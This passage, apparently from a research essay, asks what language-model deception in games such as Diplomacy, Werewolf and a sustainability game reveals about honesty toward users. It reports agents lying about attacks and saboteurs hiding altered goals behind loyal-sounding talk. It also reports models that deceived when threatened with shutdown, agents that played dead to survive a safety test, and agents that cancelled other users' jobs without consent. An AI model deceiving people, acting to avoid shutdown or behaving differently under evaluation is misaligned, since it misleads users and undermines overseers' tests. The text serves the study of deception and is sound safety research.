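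Meta also wanted Cicero to win, so one could argue that it intended the conduct that helped Cicero do so. This seems a fair defence of Cicero's silences before an attack, which came partly from one of Meta's own filters, but it would be a poor defence of a false promise of support, which Meta tried to prevent. Park and colleagues' phrase "learn to deceive" therefore fits only some of what Cicero did, because the silences came from a conflict between two of Meta's own aims.

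Often neither the rules nor the instructions mention lying. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using a sustainability game played entirely by twenty copies of GPT-5 mini. The agents build up industry and armies, attack their neighbours to seize industry, and draw on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Each turn, an agent can announce whom it will attack next turn, or that it will attack nobody. The researchers compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents then did.

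The agents' announcements were false 44 percent of the time when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65 percent of the time when it told them they were allowed to lie. Bhandary and colleagues conclude that permission amplifies an existing tendency to deceive. The 44 percent figure is weak evidence of an existing tendency, because their count treats a change of mind as a lie. An agent might announce an attack, see its neighbour build a larger army, and call off the attack.

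The rise of 21 percentage points is better evidence of deliberate deception, because agents with and without permission had similar reasons to change their plans. But even if an agent without permission were proven to have lied, it would not have broken an instruction, because the prompt did not forbid lying.

Permission also changed the kind of deception. With it, agents named one target and attacked another in 34 percent of announcements, up from 17 percent. Most other false announcements were threats that the agents didn't carry out. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4 to 2 percent of all announcements, which Bhandary and colleagues take as a sign that the agents avoided direct betrayal. But that share also depends on how often agents promised peace. If they had done so in only 4 percent of announcements, a share of 2 percent would mean that they broke half of those promises.

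In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a language model plays a game based on Secret Hitler. It has the secret role of Fascist leader, and the other players demand to know its allegiance. A law in the game forbids lying, but the incoming president can pardon offenders, so nothing enforces it. A model that lies breaks an explicit rule, but its role gives it a reason to lie, so the lie may show only which of two conflicting instructions it followed.

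### Where the conduct comes from

Cicero and DeepRole are planners, each built to win a single game. They do nothing outside that game, so they have no disposition to carry into other settings. Researchers can still learn about design methods from their games. For example, checking each message against the current plan does not make an agent's promises reliable, which would matter for any system built the same way.

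A language model's conduct in a game is weak evidence of how it acts outside the game when its assigned role explains much of that conduct. An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose a model that is honest with users would lie as a wolf in 95 percent of games, and a model that deceives users would do so in 99 percent. Seeing the lie multiplies the odds that the model deceives users by 0.99/0.95, or only about 1.04. If the models had no assigned role, and the honest one would deceive in 20 percent of games and the deceptive one in 80 percent, one deception would multiply the odds by 4.

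In Cui and colleagues' all-AI games, the effects of a player's role could easily be mistaken for signs of lying. A simple text classifier told the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1 percent accuracy. The same method told the village's own special roles, such as the seer, from ordinary villagers with 89.8 percent accuracy, although both are on the honest side. It was probably picking up what each role talks about.

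In another test, Cui and colleagues gave six models the same 200 moments from earlier games and changed only the prompt. The models used slightly more words of certainty when told they were wolves who should speak like villagers than when told they were villagers.

A hidden goal may leave little trace in an agent's messages. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) ran eight-player, all-AI games of Werewolf and changed one player's objective without changing its role, prompting it to pursue its own team's victory, its own survival, or the other team's victory. They used four models and ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective.

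When everyone played for their own team, the village won about 71 percent of games. A player on the village side who tried only to survive lowered this by about 14 percentage points on average, though few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant. Saboteurs did more damage, especially as the Seer, who can learn one player's role each night. A saboteur in that role cut the village's win rate by up to 57 points.

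The altered objectives were visible in private reasoning and secret actions. For example, the Doctor can protect one player each night. When Qwen 3.5 played the role, a loyal Doctor protected itself 6 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for one that sought only to survive. Public messages looked much the same under every objective, and the other agents mostly failed to identify the altered player even when the researchers prompted them to look for one.

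The messages differed somewhat, though. Across the four models, loyal Seers revealed their role in 36 percent of their statements and the others in 20 to 22 percent. Someone who compared many games might therefore notice a difference that no player could see in a single game.

The saboteurs were following a prompt, so the study doesn't show that models develop hidden goals of their own. It mainly shows that an agent can sound like a loyal teammate while pursuing a different goal, so friendly, consistent talk is weak evidence that the agent can be trusted to keep its promises.

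A general assistant that plays without a role is the most informative case, because the same model also works for users. The agents in *Four Bridges* come close to this case. The customer-service experiment shows why the absence of a role matters. It gave 18 models either a business incentive to deny customers what they were owed, or an explicit instruction to deny it and invent a reason. Some models rarely made false claims under the incentive alone, but most lied substantially more when instructed to. A wolf's lies resemble the instructed ones, so they are a poor guide to what the model would do under an incentive.

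Even when agents aren't assigned a role, their conduct can depend heavily on circumstances. When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. The informed agents may have shared the location because the others could now suspect them, or because the announcement made it obvious that the others needed to know. If they shared it because they risked exposure, the models may be less forthcoming when no one suspects them.

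### Tests of transfer

A direct test of whether deception spreads from games to dealings with users would train a model to deceive in a game and then measure its honesty with users. The nearest experiments used other kinds of bad conduct. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on narrow faults, such as writing insecure code, became misaligned more broadly. The effect was much smaller when the training prompt openly asked for bad conduct, for instance by telling the model it was a malicious assistant.

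By analogy, a model that learns to lie in the assigned role of a wolf, where lying is permitted, may deceive less in other work than one that learns to mislead people simply because it is rewarded, as Facebook's bargaining agents did. Permission would then affect how far deception spreads as well as whether it counts as misalignment. This is only a conjecture, since none of the training involved games.

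The protection may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that, without a system prompt, models trained with one such prompt gave misaligned answers 2 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for models trained without it. Under some evaluation prompts, the rate for the models trained with it rose to 13 percent.

A failure to transfer can be uninformative too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that training a model to lie may give it a simple reflex instead of a deceptive strategy. If a model with such a reflex treated users honestly, we could infer little about a model that had worked out for itself when deception is useful. In the customer-service study, training that rewarded deception made some of the models' lies more successful, but the models lied roughly as often as before under the business incentive.

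Methods for promoting or checking honesty have transferred more clearly between games and other tasks. Casey and colleagues tested on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, two methods from earlier research. Shifting the model's internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers reduced deception in *Four Bridges* to zero. Training the model to prefer honest answers even when its input has been disturbed reduced it to 6 percent.

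In the other direction, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports that lie detectors trained partly on transcripts of deception games worked well on AI agents carrying out hidden tasks outside games. Games supplied only a small part of the training data, so they may have contributed little to this result. Together, these results suggest that deception in games and elsewhere may have something in common inside a model, but they don't show that a model that deceives in a game will also deceive its users.

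### How far a game resembles other settings

Players usually have little at stake in a game, and higher stakes can change the result. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested three models in a game under different threats. None deceived when there was no threat or when the prompt only talked about winning and losing. When the prompt threatened shutdown, Qwen-3-235B deceived in 42 percent of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27 percent, while GPT-4o still never did. Testing without the shutdown threat would therefore have missed that two of the three models deceive under pressure.

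Stakes for others seem to matter less. When Casey and colleagues told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only one of the eight models changed its behaviour. The two studies used different models and games, so the contrast is only suggestive.

Most experiments also bring strangers together for a few hours at most. Over a longer acquaintance, people can learn an agent's habits, and the agent has more reason to protect its reputation. When agents in the sustainability game could see how truthful their neighbours had been, they made false announcements about as often as before but were less likely to promise peace and then attack. Reputation may therefore discourage the most damaging lies without making agents more honest overall.

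The human players are also unusual. Researchers recruited them from Diplomacy forums, Hanabi sites and universities, and people who play Diplomacy or Mafia expect to be lied to. Someone booking a flight through an AI agent does not expect this and may be easier to deceive, although the agent may also have less reason to deceive them.

Results from old models are hard to extend to new ones. Cicero dates from 2022, and the agents that mostly gave vague answers in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* ran on Llama 3.2. In *Four Bridges*, deception did not decrease with capability within a model family, and deception rates for the three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 6 to 90 percent. When models of the same generation differ that much, a result for one is a poor guide to the others, let alone its successors.

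An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Cicero could hardly have done so, because it saw only the board and the messages, which look the same in a league and in an experiment. A general language model that receives the rules of Avalon could well treat the game as a test, or as play in which nothing matters. The experiments that put language models among people in Avalon and Mafia did not vary whether the model had reason to see the game this way, so they can't show how much it affects the results.

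An AI can behave differently in a test without being aware that it is being tested. Park and colleagues cite a case from 2020 in which AI agents learned to play dead during a safety test meant to eliminate the variants that replicated fastest. An agent that happened to keep still during the test survived, whether or not it represented anything as a test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports models that looked safe without a system prompt but worse with certain prompts. This result doesn't require the models to have recognised an evaluation either. Good conduct in a game may likewise depend on features of the prompt that are absent elsewhere.

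### Well-behaved agents in a bad group

Both arguments concern a single agent, but groups can do badly even if no member deceives or breaks a promise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one AI agent serving several users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The tests involved only AIs and used practical settings rather than games. In one, agents for up to 16 researchers had to run jobs on a shared computing budget too small for them all.

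Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 percent of the best possible value with a single coordinating agent, but only 30 percent with separate agents that could message each other. The Opus 5 agents never cancelled or cut back another user's job without consent. GPT and Qwen agents often did, and their teams usually scored higher in the runs where this happened. An inspector looking for bad conduct by individual agents would have preferred the Opus 5 team and missed how poorly it performed as a group.

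In larger teams, many agents never acted, and nobody took responsibility for setting priorities. Adding a lead agent improved results at every team size. When told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single coordinator.

The sustainability game had the opposite pattern. Permission to lie raised the share of agents that survived from 26 to 40 percent when they could not see each other's records, and from 32 to 47 percent when they could. Agents allowed to lie made more false announcements but also preserved more of the biosphere. The study used one small model, and it is unclear why lying helped, but the result is another reason not to infer a group's safety from its members' honesty.

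### What games are good for

Despite these limits, games provide evidence that is hard to get elsewhere. A game ends with a recorded result, and researchers can compare what an agent said with what it did. Outside games, when a chatbot tells a customer that it will pass on a complaint, the customer rarely finds out whether it did. Researchers can also replay a game with one condition changed, as Casey and colleagues did when they told every agent that someone knew the secret.

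Games are especially useful for testing a stated design goal. Meta said what honesty should mean for Cicero, and Cicero's games exposed both messages that contradicted its plan and ways of misleading people that the goal did not cover. The excuses that Markus Zijlstra recalled in Dharna and colleagues' collection are an example of the latter, because no filter compared them with what Cicero had read. A developer could learn from such a failure without settling whether Cicero was disposed to deceive.

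The table applies these points to claims that people might draw from a game.

| Claim | What a game can do | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| This agent never deceives anyone | Refute it with one confirmed case | Requires knowing what the agent knew or planned |
| A design for honest messages works | Support or weaken it | Only for the kinds of statement that the design covers |
| This agent keeps its word when breaking it pays | Support or weaken it | Only for temptations like those in the game |
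| AI agents can mislead people | Support it | The rate depends on the model and the players |
| A model that lied as a wolf will lie to users | Not touch it | The assigned role already explains the lie |
| An assistant that deceived without a role will deceive users | Support it a little | Needs a test outside the game |
| An assistant that played honestly will be honest with users | Support it very little | Higher stakes or another prompt may change its conduct |
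| An agent behaves the same when nobody checks | Not touch it, unless the experiment varies the checking | The agent may respond to signs of a test |
| Agents that behave well one by one form a good group | Weaken it | The group may fail through poor coordination |
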